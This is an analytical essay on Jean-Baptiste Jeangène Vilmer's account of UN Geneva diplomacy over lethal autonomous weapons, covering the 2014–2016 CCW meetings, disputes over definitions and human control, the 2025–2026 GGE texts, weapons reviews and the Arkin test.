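# Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer on the Geneva Diplomacy of Autonomous Weapons

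## The author, his article and the first Geneva talks

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer is a French philosopher, jurist and political scientist. He was a member of France's delegation at the first three United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A few months after the third meeting, he wrote an account of it for the French journal *Politique étrangère*. *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016) describes how states argued about weapons that most of them believed did not yet exist, what each camp wanted from the wording of the conclusions, and why he expected a non-binding code of good practice rather than a ban.

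As a working definition, a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *Terminator Ethics*, an earlier essay by Jeangène Vilmer (2014), pointed out that the US government, the UN's special rapporteur on executions and the NGO Human Rights Watch all used some version of this definition. How narrowly to read it is a separate question. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the expected military advantage, and bans weapons that cause superfluous injury. It applies only in armed conflict, so police who used an autonomous weapon against rioters would be subject to human rights law instead.

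### A treaty that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. The United Nations' *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014) lists five, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980), mines and booby traps (amended in 1996), incendiary weapons (1980), blinding lasers (1995) and explosive remnants of war (2003). The parties can therefore deal with a new weapon by adding a protocol, without reopening the rest. The protocol on blinding lasers is the most relevant to LAWS because states adopted it before any army had fielded such lasers, and supporters of a ban on LAWS often cite it.

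Decisions require consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. The convention had 123 parties in 2016, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), the NGO coalition that asks for a preventive ban, so a single party could block a sixth protocol that the other 122 wanted. The rule also governs smaller steps, such as the next year's mandate. Jeangène Vilmer writes that the NGOs were no longer fooled by states that cared more about keeping the subject in the CCW, where consensus gives them some control, than about moving the discussion forward. The rule still applied a decade after his article. In the transcript of the second session of 2026 (United Nations, 2026), the chair reminds delegates that they must still formulate the elements of an instrument "by consensus".

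### How the subject reached the CCW

States first debated autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, when Christof Heyns, then UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" in which he called for a moratorium. Twenty states replied. The most detailed record of these months is *Report on Activities* by Mary Wareham (2014) of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign. She names six states that asked at the debate for the CCW to take up the matter: Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

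In a later chapter, *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022), Jeangène Vilmer credits France alone with proposing the CCW, citing the French statement of 30 May, whereas Wareham lists six states, including France. Of the six, only France was due to chair the CCW's annual meeting in November 2013, through Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel. That October, Simon-Michel told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that "an appropriate disarmament forum" should discuss the robots. Sixteen states there supported the CCW.

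On 15 November 2013 the parties adopted a mandate for a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014 "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, after which the chair would report "under his own responsibility". Delegates could not negotiate or adopt conclusions. Wareham recalls that a single objection would have blocked even this limited mandate, and that activists celebrated when none came. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, had also asked for the talks to be held in the CCW, so the choice of forum did not yet divide supporters of a ban from opponents. But it did change the subject of the talks. The Human Rights Council would have discussed the right to life and policing, whereas discussions in the CCW concern whether armies can use a weapon lawfully in war.

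### The meeting of May 2014

The first meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) reported record attendance and discussion of technical, ethical, legal and military themes. France strongly influenced how the debate began. Simon-Michel chaired the meeting and led the military session himself, giving the technical session to Germany's ambassador, the ethical session to Brazil's, and the two legal sessions to Mali's and Sierra Leone's. The eighteen invited experts were all men, and three came from French institutions.

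The technical session included a debate between two roboticists who had disagreed for years. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that well-designed machines could spare civilians by behaving better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield answered that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell a civilian from a combatant. He added that no calculation can weigh military advantage against civilian lives, which is why the law leaves that judgement to an experienced commander. He also said that nobody could know how rival systems would behave when they met. After a silence, Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace laureate, asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever built a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties.

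Arkin called a ban premature, but Wareham records that he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and established whether the humanitarian benefits were real. Jeangène Vilmer's article cites Arkin for the idea of measuring robots against human soldiers but does not mention his support for a moratorium.

Something similar happened to Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, who spoke on the second afternoon. Sassòli argued that computers might one day distinguish civilians from combatants as well as soldiers do, that they process information faster, and that they do not rape. Jeangène Vilmer quotes him as saying that a system should recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a human being would", but omits two qualifications that Wareham noted. Sassòli had also said that computers could not yet make the distinction between civilians and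 combatants, and that predictability was imperative. France's delegation immediately asked him what "predictable" meant.

The choice of speakers affected the legal debate. Sassòli shared the panel with Nils Melzer and Matthew Waxman, and Pakistan's delegate observed that all three thought LAWS were not inherently illegal. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied from the floor that other legal experts disagreed. One of them, Heyns, spoke the next morning and called LAWS exactly the situation the Martens Clause exists for. That clause, from 1899, places people whom no specific treaty protects under "the laws of humanity" and the demands of public conscience. Waxman and Heyns left with opposite impressions of the week. Waxman wrote to the Arms Control Association that many states saw existing law as "a robust framework" for new weapons, while Heyns maintained that new legal concepts would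 be necessary.

Five states asked for a ban. Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan did so on the opening day and Cuba on the last. Ecuador and Pakistan wanted it in the form of a new CCW protocol. In the closing session, Austria instead called on states to freeze their current programmes and start no new ones, in effect a moratorium. Its delegate argued that "not everything that is technically possible should be developed". By contrast, France had argued in the military session the afternoon before that humans should remain the only ones to decide, but that it was premature to take a definitive stand while the advantages and drawbacks of such systems were so poorly defined.

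Austria and France both started from how little was known about autonomous weapons. Austria concluded that development should stop until more was known, while France wanted discussion to continue and development to be left alone in the meantime. Their underlying disagreement was about the burden of proof. The US delegate raised this openly in the legal session, asking where that burden lies when someone calls a weapon unlawful in itself. Nobody settled the question in 2014, and much of what Jeangène Vilmer describes two years later is the same dispute.

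Simon-Michel's four-page report is cited by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI as document CCW/MSP/2014/3 of 11 June 2014. Delegates saw a draft on the last afternoon and accepted it with minimal edits, since he alone was responsible for its content. According to Wareham's summary, the report describes most delegations as better informed about LAWS but unwilling to say where the talks should lead. It lists the options they had mentioned, from exchanging information and developing best practices to a moratorium on research and a preventive ban. On the military side, it notes that some speakers expected a transformation of warfare, while others saw little interest in deploying weapons that commanders could not control.

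The report also mentions "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real control over each use of force. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* took this as a sign of "emerging consensus", and Wareham used the same words. The phrase overstates what the report says. According to Wareham's own summary, the report records that many speakers found the notion potentially useful and others wanted to study it further, and the United States and India both sounded reluctant.

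### Who came, and who spoke

Jeangène Vilmer gives these attendance figures for the three informal meetings:

| Meeting | Chair | States | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | France | 87 | 18 |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Germany | 90 | 30 |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Germany | 95 | 34 |

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gives the same numbers of states for 2014 and 2015 and 94 for 2016, an unimportant difference. Jeangène Vilmer wrote in his 2014 essay that 24 national delegations had spoken at the first meeting. Wareham lists 30 opening statements, including one that France emailed for lack of time, and several states, including China, Israel and Cuba, spoke only in later sessions. So 24 is too low. He may have counted only the written statements that delegations supplied, but he does not explain the figure.

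A state's attendance is weak evidence that it held firm views. By Wareham's count, only 48 states had expressed a view on autonomous weapons by the end of the 2014 meeting, and few had a national policy.

### The author as delegate and analyst

Jeangène Vilmer trained in philosophy, law and political science, wrote his thesis on military intervention for humanitarian reasons, and studied drones, targeted killing and military robots at McGill University in Montreal from 2011 to 2013. In *Robots létaux autonomes*, Jeangène Vilmer (2012) discussed the coming generation of weapons five months before the Human Rights Council debate. From 2013 to 2016, according to his *CV abrégé* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2024), he worked on the foreign ministry's policy planning staff, where his files included armed drones and autonomous weapons. An order of 31 May 2016 made him director of IRSEM, the defence ministry's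 institute for strategic research, which he led until 2022, before becoming ambassador to Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. He therefore attended the April 2016 meeting as a foreign ministry official and published his account of it as the head of a defence ministry institute. According to a note on the article's first page, he speaks for himself alone.

Much of the article's value comes from Jeangène Vilmer being both a delegate and a researcher. He heard the exchanges he quotes and knew what his own side was trying to obtain. He also listened as a philosopher, and in the 2022 chapter he says that holding both roles let him watch states draw on ethical theories, mostly without knowing it.

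It also has a drawback, which shows in how he assigns motives. When Egypt, Switzerland and Ireland argue that the debate should cover non-lethal weapons too, he treats the argument as part of a strategy to move the subject to friendlier forums. When governments play for time, he allows that this is partly a manoeuvre but vouches for their "sincere" conviction that a decision would be premature. "C'est de la prudence," he adds. Both readings may be right, but he asks only one side for evidence of good faith. In 2014 he had been harder on governments, describing a very narrow definition of LAWS as a way for states to make the problem disappear. In 2016 he reports France's own narrow definition without such comment.

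Jeangène Vilmer's forecast also calls for care because he was working for the outcome he predicted. The code of conduct that he calls both the most probable and the most desirable outcome was his own proposal. He had put the model for it to the foreign ministry in an internal note of 18 July 2014, two months after the first meeting. Wareham, whose report is the main check on his account of 2014, was working just as openly for a ban.

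### The article in French and in English

The article runs to twelve pages and deals mainly with the third meeting, in April 2016. Jeangène Vilmer says he will write less about the substance of the questions than about process, negotiation and the balance of power, although he argues the substance on nearly every page. He reports that states had for the first time adopted recommendations by consensus, including one for a formal expert group from 2017. He attributes this to impatience and a wish for some result after three years. Another, plainer cause was that the 2016 mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), allowed the meeting to agree on recommendations, whereas the 2014 mandate had provided only for a chair's report.

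An English version, *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, appeared on the website of the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* on 27 September 2016. It is mostly a translation, but the few changes affect how one reads the author.

Only the French text states that the recommendations met France's conditions. France had wanted the expert group endorsed and no mention of a possible preventive ban, and it got both. It would also have liked the recommendations to describe LAWS as fully autonomous. They did not, but there would be other occasions to revisit the wording. This is the most revealing passage in the article because it shows what one negotiating party wanted and what it got. The French text ends by advising the government that, having brought the subject to the CCW, France must take care that it does not spread to other forums. The English version puts this warning in the middle.

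The English version adds philosophy and a broader ending. In it, Jeangène Vilmer identifies himself as a consequentialist, someone who judges whether an act is right by its results. He criticises opponents who hold that killing by machine is wrong in itself, and writes that their position seems to rest on "a belief without reason". He already complains of grand and vague slogans in the French version, but does not say there which moral theory the complaint comes from. He is also blunter about the great powers in the English version, writing that China used the possible link between LAWS and nuclear weapons to silence debate. He concludes that a preventive ban, and arms control for such weapons generally, is "illusory" because an AI arms race is already under way and can only be managed.

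The pool of states that might join the supporters of a ban is "assez réduit" (rather small) in the French version but "will shrink" in the English one, a small difference that matters to anyone who wants to test his predictions.

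## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and how much human control

Jeangène Vilmer writes that delegates argued at the first two meetings about how to define LAWS, and in April 2016 about whether they needed a definition at all. China's delegate insisted that "first, we must know what autonomy means". Canada's delegate saw no use in debating autonomy out of context, and many states also wanted to move on to something more concrete. The NGOs in particular suspected that anyone who demanded a definition before anything else wanted to block the talks.

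The delegations settled on a working definition and left the final one for later. This had precedent, since the negotiators of earlier disarmament treaties usually agreed on definitions near the end. But Brazil's delegate pointed out that those negotiators could ban weapons without defining them exactly because they had known them for decades and understood their effects perfectly, whereas nobody had seen a lethal autonomous weapons system.

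Jeangène Vilmer accepts Brazil's point, though the CCW's preventive protocol on blinding lasers does not fit it well. When states adopted that protocol in 1995, they did know what injury they wanted to prevent. A LAWS need not cause any special injury. It differs from other weapons in how the decision to attack is made, which is much harder to observe than a wound.

### France's definition

France wanted a common "characterisation" of LAWS but did not make it a condition for talking. It also offered its own, which Jeangène Vilmer calls very precise and therefore restrictive. A LAWS, for France, has all of these features:

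- It is mobile. The SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun on the border between the two Koreans states, therefore fails at once.
- It adapts to its surroundings on land, at sea or in the air and, in the French version of the article, to the behaviour of those around it.
- It selects a target and fires a lethal munition without any human supervising or approving the attack.
- It has no link whatsoever, for communication or control, with the chain of command.
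- It learns by itself as conditions change, so nobody can fully predict its behaviour.

France concluded that no such weapon existed, and it distinguished LAWS from three kinds that did. With a remotely operated weapon, such as an armed drone, a person far away decides whether to fire. A supervised weapon finds and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An automatic weapon may need no operator once it is switched on, but it always reacts to the same signal in the same way. In his 2014 essay, Jeangène Vilmer compared automatic weapons to vending machines. An autonomous system works out whether and when to act in a changing environment, which makes it less predictable. He added that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum, and that one weapon can be autonomous in its movement and automatic in its firing.

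Missile-defence systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome are easy to classify. They can fire without waiting for an order, but they follow fixed rules, so France counts them as automatic rather than autonomous.

The MQ-9 Reaper drone is harder to classify. A piloted Reaper is remotely operated and clearly not a LAWS. Jeangène Vilmer notes that an autonomous one would look the same because the difference would be in the software. He quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who wrote that a country would struggle even to know which of the two its adversary had used. A further difficulty, which Jeangène Vilmer does not discuss, is that human control could change during a flight. If new software let a Reaper find and attack targets alone while its crew kept the satellite link open, France would class it as supervised. If the crew then closed the link, or an enemy jammed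 it, the same aircraft would move much closer to being a LAWS.

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Jeangène Vilmer later classed the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions, as only partially autonomous. France would not count a loitering munition as a LAWS unless it could learn by itself, even if it had lost contact with its operator and picked out a vehicle to destroy. France's definition therefore excludes the loitering munitions closest to what the public means by a "killer robot".

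### What each side gains from the wording

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, proposed a much broader definition. *Autonomous weapons* (2016), its statement for the opening day of the April meeting, applies the term to any weapon with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. This includes missile defences, the Reaper with new software and any loitering munition that chooses its own target. The ICRC wanted to learn from weapons already in service, which armies control by limiting their tasks, their targets, and where and for how long they operate. This experience could help states decide how much autonomy to accept.

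Jeangène Vilmer reports this reasoning fairly, but he thinks a broad definition also helps opponents of LAWS by making the subject "less futuristic and more real". His best evidence, in the 2014 essay, concerns a poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, which found most Americans opposed to *totally* autonomous lethal robots. The NGO PAX cited the poll without the word "totally", so public alarm about an imaginary weapon could spread to real ones. States with advanced weapons had reason to resist a broad definition, because the ICRC was asking them to explain how humans control the systems they already use, and few would want to describe how their missile defences work.

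Whether LAWS existed also depended on how they were defined, so two sides that disagreed could both be right by their own definitions. The German chair's first draft of the 2016 recommendations recorded a common understanding that LAWS did not exist. Pakistan objected, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an NGO, maintained that several states were developing them.

The word "lethal" caused a separate dispute. In Jeangène Vilmer's reading, opponents wanted to drop it to take the subject to the Human Rights Council. That reading makes sense for police weapons, such as a robot that fires rubber bullets at rioters, which fall outside the CCW.

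The ICRC argues for dropping "lethal" because whether a weapon kills depends on the context of its use. This reason has nothing to do with policing. Jeangène Vilmer conceded in 2014 that the adjective is "contingent". IHL also protects civilians from injury and their homes from destruction, so an autonomous weapon that maims people or flattens houses raises the same legal questions as one that kills. The CCW already bans a weapon designed to blind. A government can therefore want "lethal" removed and still want the talks to stay in the CCW. The ICRC took this position, urging the CCW's parties in the same statement to spend their future meetings working out the limits of autonomy. The strategic reading may explain why some delegations raised the point, but it does not rebut the ICRC's argument.

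### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

In 2016, most supporters of a ban wanted to prohibit weapons that lacked "meaningful human control". According to the 2014 essay, they had adopted this phrase because NGOs understood that nobody would build fully autonomous weapons and that the real debate was about how much control people should keep over partially autonomous ones. Their usual example of meaningless control was a person who presses "fire" each time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the target.

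The fullest account of the standard from its supporters is *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the delegates by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC). The two groups argue that people must control the selection and engagement of targets, which means deciding when, where and how to use a weapon, against whom, and with what effects. People must have this control over each attack, not only over the operation as a whole. The groups give moral and legal reasons. A human being can feel the weight of a killing and hold back. Telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on reading a tone of voice or a gesture. And courts can hardly punish a commander for an attack he could not have prevented.

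At least nine states mentioned human control in 2014 and at least 27 did in 2015, by the memorandum's count. Human Rights Watch and IHRC admit, however, that states would need to agree on a clear definition before the standard became useful.

France objected that the concept was vague and that it contradicted full autonomy. The concept is vague, but so is much of the ethics of war. Jeangène Vilmer made this point himself in 2014, when he compared it to just cause, last resort and proportionality, which are also debatable. He told states that they had no reason to fear the discussion, but he expected the vagueness to prevent a consensus on a ban.

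The charge of contradiction is weaker. France reasoned that a weapon under meaningful human control would, by definition, not be autonomous. The NGOs agree, and for them this is the standard's purpose, since requiring meaningful human control amounts to banning fully autonomous weapons.

Jeangène Vilmer also undercuts the objection in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, where he writes that military planning lets humans remain in "relative control" of LAWS, because a commander still decides when and where to deploy them. If so, some human control is compatible with full autonomy, and the remaining question is whether that much control is enough. Human Rights Watch and IHRC want a human decision for each attack, while France stressed the commander's judgement before launch. In 2016, the ICRC considered it unclear whether control during development and deployment could make up for having little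 or none when the weapon attacks.

A 2012 Pentagon directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is easier to meet than control, because a commander can exercise judgment when launching a weapon and have no means of stopping it afterwards. Britain spoke in 2016 of "an evolving intelligent partnership between operators and computers". Jeangène Vilmer finds neither wording more precise than the one France rejected. He had noted in 2014 that the British counted programming as a form of control, so a weapon acting without supervision could still be "under human control".

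The German chair proposed "appropriate human involvement" as a compromise phrase, whose main advantage was that no delegation had used it before. In the final recommendations, states did not commit even to this. They agreed only that *views* on appropriate human involvement were of critical importance and deserved further consideration.

### Does France reject only what nobody wants?

France and Britain both thought that fully autonomous weapons would have no military use. A state that defines LAWS as fully autonomous weapons therefore gives up nothing by rejecting them, and the debate does not cover its real programmes. Jeangène Vilmer described this in 2014 as one "strategy of states". His example was Japan, which defined LAWS as fully autonomous and, in the same statement, doubted that anyone needed to develop them. He also quoted a policy brief in which the Norwegian institute PRIO warned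 campaigners about governments that would support a ban but set "the threshold for autonomy so high" that none of their own robots came under it. He still favoured a restrictive definition, to keep armed drones and missile defences out of the debate, but he called full autonomy a "false problem".

The code of conduct that Jeangène Vilmer proposed in 2016 has the same difficulty. One of its conditions is that humans can switch off the weapon's autonomous mode, which requires a permanent link to the weapon. He admits in the French version that such a weapon would not really be autonomous, and in the English version he expects any future LAWS to have a human supervisor. France's definition excludes supervised weapons, so the code would regulate weapons that his own delegation did not count as LAWS.

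He returned to the problem as a member of the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister. The committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) defines a LAWS as a lethal weapon that humans have programmed to be capable of "changing its own rules of operation", particularly for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. It can also compute decisions and act on them without the military command assessing the situation.

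The Committee then introduced the category of partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS). After assessing the situation, the command can assign a PALWS tasks such as identifying, intercepting and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. Safeguards must prevent failures and misuse, and stop commanders from neglecting their duty to assess and report. The Committee rejected LAWS but accepted PALWS on conditions. For example, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission under way, and one PALWS may not give another a mission outside the original framework without approval.

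In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) himself asked whether France was defining LAWS as "something nobody ever wanted" and thereby legitimising the more realistic PALWS. He called the concern legitimate, but replied that the word "autonomous" suggests an all-or-nothing property, whereas armies will add autonomy by degrees. He argued that the PALWS category directs the discussion to the weapons that matter without legitimising them, since their acceptability depends on the conditions.

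This is a good defence of the vocabulary. "PALWS" describes weapons that armies are buying, and the conditions are substantive. The Committee also took LAWS more seriously than the objection assumes. It thought an enemy state or a terrorist group was likely to use them, and it recommended research into ways of countering them. If the Committee is right, France might give up something of value by renouncing LAWS. But Jeangène Vilmer cannot rely much on this point, because he writes in the same article that no one wants a fully autonomous weapon.

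The reply fails as a defence of France's diplomacy. One of the Committee's guiding principles is that any future refusal of LAWS, "whether under French or international law", should not extend to PALWS so long as human command is maintained. That would keep the Harop and the Kargu-2 outside a treaty ban, and only the Committee's advice would govern how France used such weapons. If PALWS are the relevant category, as Jeangène Vilmer argues, negotiations about LAWS in the French sense would not address it. This is the effect he criticised in 2014, whether or not the Committee intended it.

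The boundary between the two categories is also uncertain. The Defence Ethics Committee insists that no "autonomous" system defines its own rules, because humans write the software, including any rule that lets the system disregard other rules. In a footnote, it adds that some experts consider the idea of a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms. The Committee also could not rule out that, in exceptional cases, commanders would accept a weapon that overrides its specifications if this gave them an advantage. It therefore based the distinction on technical and organisational safeguards and on how people use the weapon.

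### The wording in 2025 and 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) replaced the informal meetings in 2017 and was still arguing about the same words almost a decade later. Its chair from 2024, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented.

*Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Russia's delegate argued that lethality requires "as a very minimum" the ending of lives. The delegate allowed that it might include harm to health, but not damage to objects. Singapore suggested "weapons that are designed to kill", and Israel, South Korea and the United States also supported narrow readings. Norway's delegate replied that the group would then be dealing only with anti-personnel weapons, although IHL covers much more. Delegates also disagreed about whether a weapon had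 to identify, select *and* engage targets by itself to count as autonomous. Switzerland was sceptical of any outcome that both required all three functions and covered only lethal systems.

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) sets a cumulative test for a LAWS. The system must combine at least one weapon with other technology, and together they must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human has set the target's parameters. The draft also treats lethality broadly, so it includes systems used only to injure people or damage objects. A final clause allows states to exclude certain types of system later.

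The draft does not require a weapon to be mobile, to learn by itself or to have no link to the chain of command, all of which France considered essential in 2016. A missile-defence system in automatic mode, the Reaper with new software and a loitering munition that finds its own target all seem to fit the draft's wording. On existing weapons and lethality, the draft is closer to the ICRC's 2016 position than to France's. Delegates reached this wording inside the CCW, which counts against the idea that a looser reading of "lethal" would move the subject to another forum.

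On control, the December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of LAWS lawful. States *should* ensure it, among other measures, by:

- keeping LAWS under a responsible chain of command;
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- making sure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
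- building in a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The French Committee considers a weapon a LAWS if it can change its own rules, but here that ability is something states should prevent a LAWS from having.

The United States refused the term "human control" in March 2026. Its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). Many other delegations rejected this wording as too weak to protect civilians. Some delegations objected that existing texts of international humanitarian law do not mention human control. Pakistan answered that what mattered was whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century.

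The characterisation, by then paragraph 25 of a draft report, was still in dispute when the last session opened on 31 August. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea's delegate again asks to add "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the paragraph's first sentence. Panama's delegate had already rejected limiting the paragraph to weapons that kill, because "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. Ireland's delegate had warned that adding "lethal force" would upset a careful compromise.

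Ireland and other states also worried about a newer sentence that excluded weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets. The Irish delegate argued that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less one can rely on the operator's original assessment of the target.

On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair put an interpretation on record. In the United Nations transcript, he explains that the test is what a system "is capable of", not the purpose it was designed for. A "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, so a loitering munition that a crew sends against a convoy they have already picked out would not count as a LAWS. If the personnel give the weapon only a class of targets and it selects among them, it is a LAWS. This would include a loitering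 munition that searches an area for any radar.

The report passed by consensus that evening with the phrase "control and human judgment." Türkiye's delegate had already said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with IHL but wanted each state to decide its form. Austria's delegate, who wanted humans always to remain in control, regretted that a few delegations had obtained "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute.

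## His case for regulation: law, ethics and predictability

Jeangène Vilmer's reasons for preferring rules to a ban begin with the law.

### What existing law can settle

The legal argument in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* has five steps:

1. IHL applies to LAWS, as all the states in Geneva accepted.
2. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to check whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.
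3. The reviewers consider the normal use they expect at the time. They need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.
4. Nobody can prove that LAWS will comply with IHL, or that they will not, because the weapons do not exist yet.
5. IHL therefore gives no ground for calling LAWS unlawful in themselves, and a ban would be premature.

In the third step, he answers the objection that a dictator might turn LAWS on his own people or a terrorist might steal them. He treats both as security risks and quotes the jurist Hugo Grotius, who observed in 1625 that pirates sail the seas and thieves wear swords. This rebuts only the objection about deliberate abuse, so a weapon that hits civilians when an army uses it as intended would still fail the review.

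Jeangène Vilmer was less neutral about the fourth step in the French version of his 2014 essay. He wrote there that complying with IHL takes deliberation, for which people are better equipped than computers. A soldier may lawfully shoot a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting but not a combatant too badly wounded to fight, so no programmer can reduce the rule to "combatant, fire; civilian, do not fire". He found it hard to imagine LAWS complying unless a human stayed in permanent communication with the machine. The English version omits this passage. He added that nothing ruled out a capable machine one day, but in 2014 he plainly thought it more likely that machines would be unable to comply.

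The conclusion holds only for existing law. States that ban a weapon by treaty make new law and need not show that the old law already forbade it. Supporters of a ban can therefore agree with Sassòli that "a prohibition cannot be based on IHL" and appeal to precaution instead. Jeangène Vilmer replied in 2014 that precaution can also count against a ban, since a ban might lead to more deaths if LAWS turned out to spare civilians. But a mistaken moratorium is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to allow the weapons, because states can lift a moratorium when good evidence arrives. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an appeal to the states meeting in November 2026, warns that the risks will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed such weapons widely.

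### Legal weapons reviews

Weapons reviews dominated the legal debate in April 2016. The ICRC had sent states a questionnaire about their review procedures but did not ask for the results, which it accepted were confidential. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* lists eleven states that described their procedures: Belgium, Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only China and India recognised neither a duty to carry out reviews nor an interest in doing so. Jeangène Vilmer does not give their reasons.

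He writes that many states were sharing their procedures for the first time. But five of the eleven he lists had already given short outlines in 2015, according to a briefing paper for the same meeting by Article 36, a British NGO named after the provision.

The ICRC called the reviews necessary but insufficient. Its legal adviser Gilles Giacca said the decisive question is when and where an army deploys a weapon, which a review of the weapon alone cannot settle. The ICRC also insisted that reviews could not replace the debate among states.

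The briefing paper adds practical reasons. Fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process. No international body checks the reviews, no common standard governs them, and Article 36 found no evidence that they had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. More fundamentally, it noted that reviewers compare a weapon with the existing rules, and no rule stated how much human control an attack requires. Reviewers in two countries could therefore apply the law in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

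This weakens Jeangène Vilmer's 2014 claim that the law itself was the first safeguard. He argued that weapons that could not respect IHL would never enter service, partly because reviews would stop them. That requires every state that might build LAWS to review them seriously, and by his own account two large military powers did not accept the duty to conduct reviews.

### The Arkin test

States need a way to find out whether LAWS will respect the law. Jeangène Vilmer adopts the "Arkin test" from the military ethicist George Lucas, who named it after Ronald Arkin. A robot passes the test, and an army may deploy it, once it has been shown to respect the law of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. He argues that it would be unreasonable to demand that machines be infallible, since people commit war crimes.

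Jeangène Vilmer suggested in 2014 that testing could begin at once. Researchers would show a system videos of people, have it identify and characterise their behaviour, and compare its answers with those of humans. Drawing on Lucas and the philosopher Bradley Strawser, he also argued that a state fighting a just war would have a moral duty to deploy a machine that passed, because it must spare its soldiers unnecessary risk.

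Arkin argues that machines, unlike soldiers, do not act out of fear or vengeance. Jeangène Vilmer grants that they also lack compassion and will not refuse a criminal order.

The video test would measure recognition, which is only part of what the law requires. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) lists what a person must weigh before an attack that may kill civilians: what destroying the target is meant to achieve, what other weapons or methods are available, and what will happen if the attack waits. A film of a street does not contain this information.

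The test also doesn't specify whether machines must match the average conscript or a well-trained soldier who obeys the law. And it compares error rates, although the harm to civilians depends on the total number of errors. Suppose soldiers make 100 attacks and 4 are unlawful. Machines with half that error rate would pass the test, but if they were cheap enough for an army to make 1,000 attacks with them, 20 would be unlawful.

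Sparrow rejects the comparison. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. We expect full compliance from soldiers because they are capable of it, even if few achieve it. This argument is convincing about blame, but less so about the choice between two lawful weapons, because a commander who ignored their error rates would be reckless.

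Errors also raise the question of who is responsible for them. Sparrow had earlier imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, and asked whom a court should try. The philosophers Simpson and Müller replied that responsibility can still be assigned and that some malfunctions could be permissible, depending on how much risk one may impose on others. Someone therefore has to set a tolerable level of error and justify it. The Arkin test sets it at the human level with little justification.

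Jeangène Vilmer thinks responsibility would be harder to establish but not impossible, and names the state, the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander as candidates. But a court might find neither the commander nor the programmer guilty if the commander relied on a weapon that had passed its test and the programmer had followed the specification. A soldier who made the same error as the weapon could stand trial, so an army using autonomous weapons could have the same error rate as one using soldiers but much less accountability.

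### Dignity and the Martens Clause

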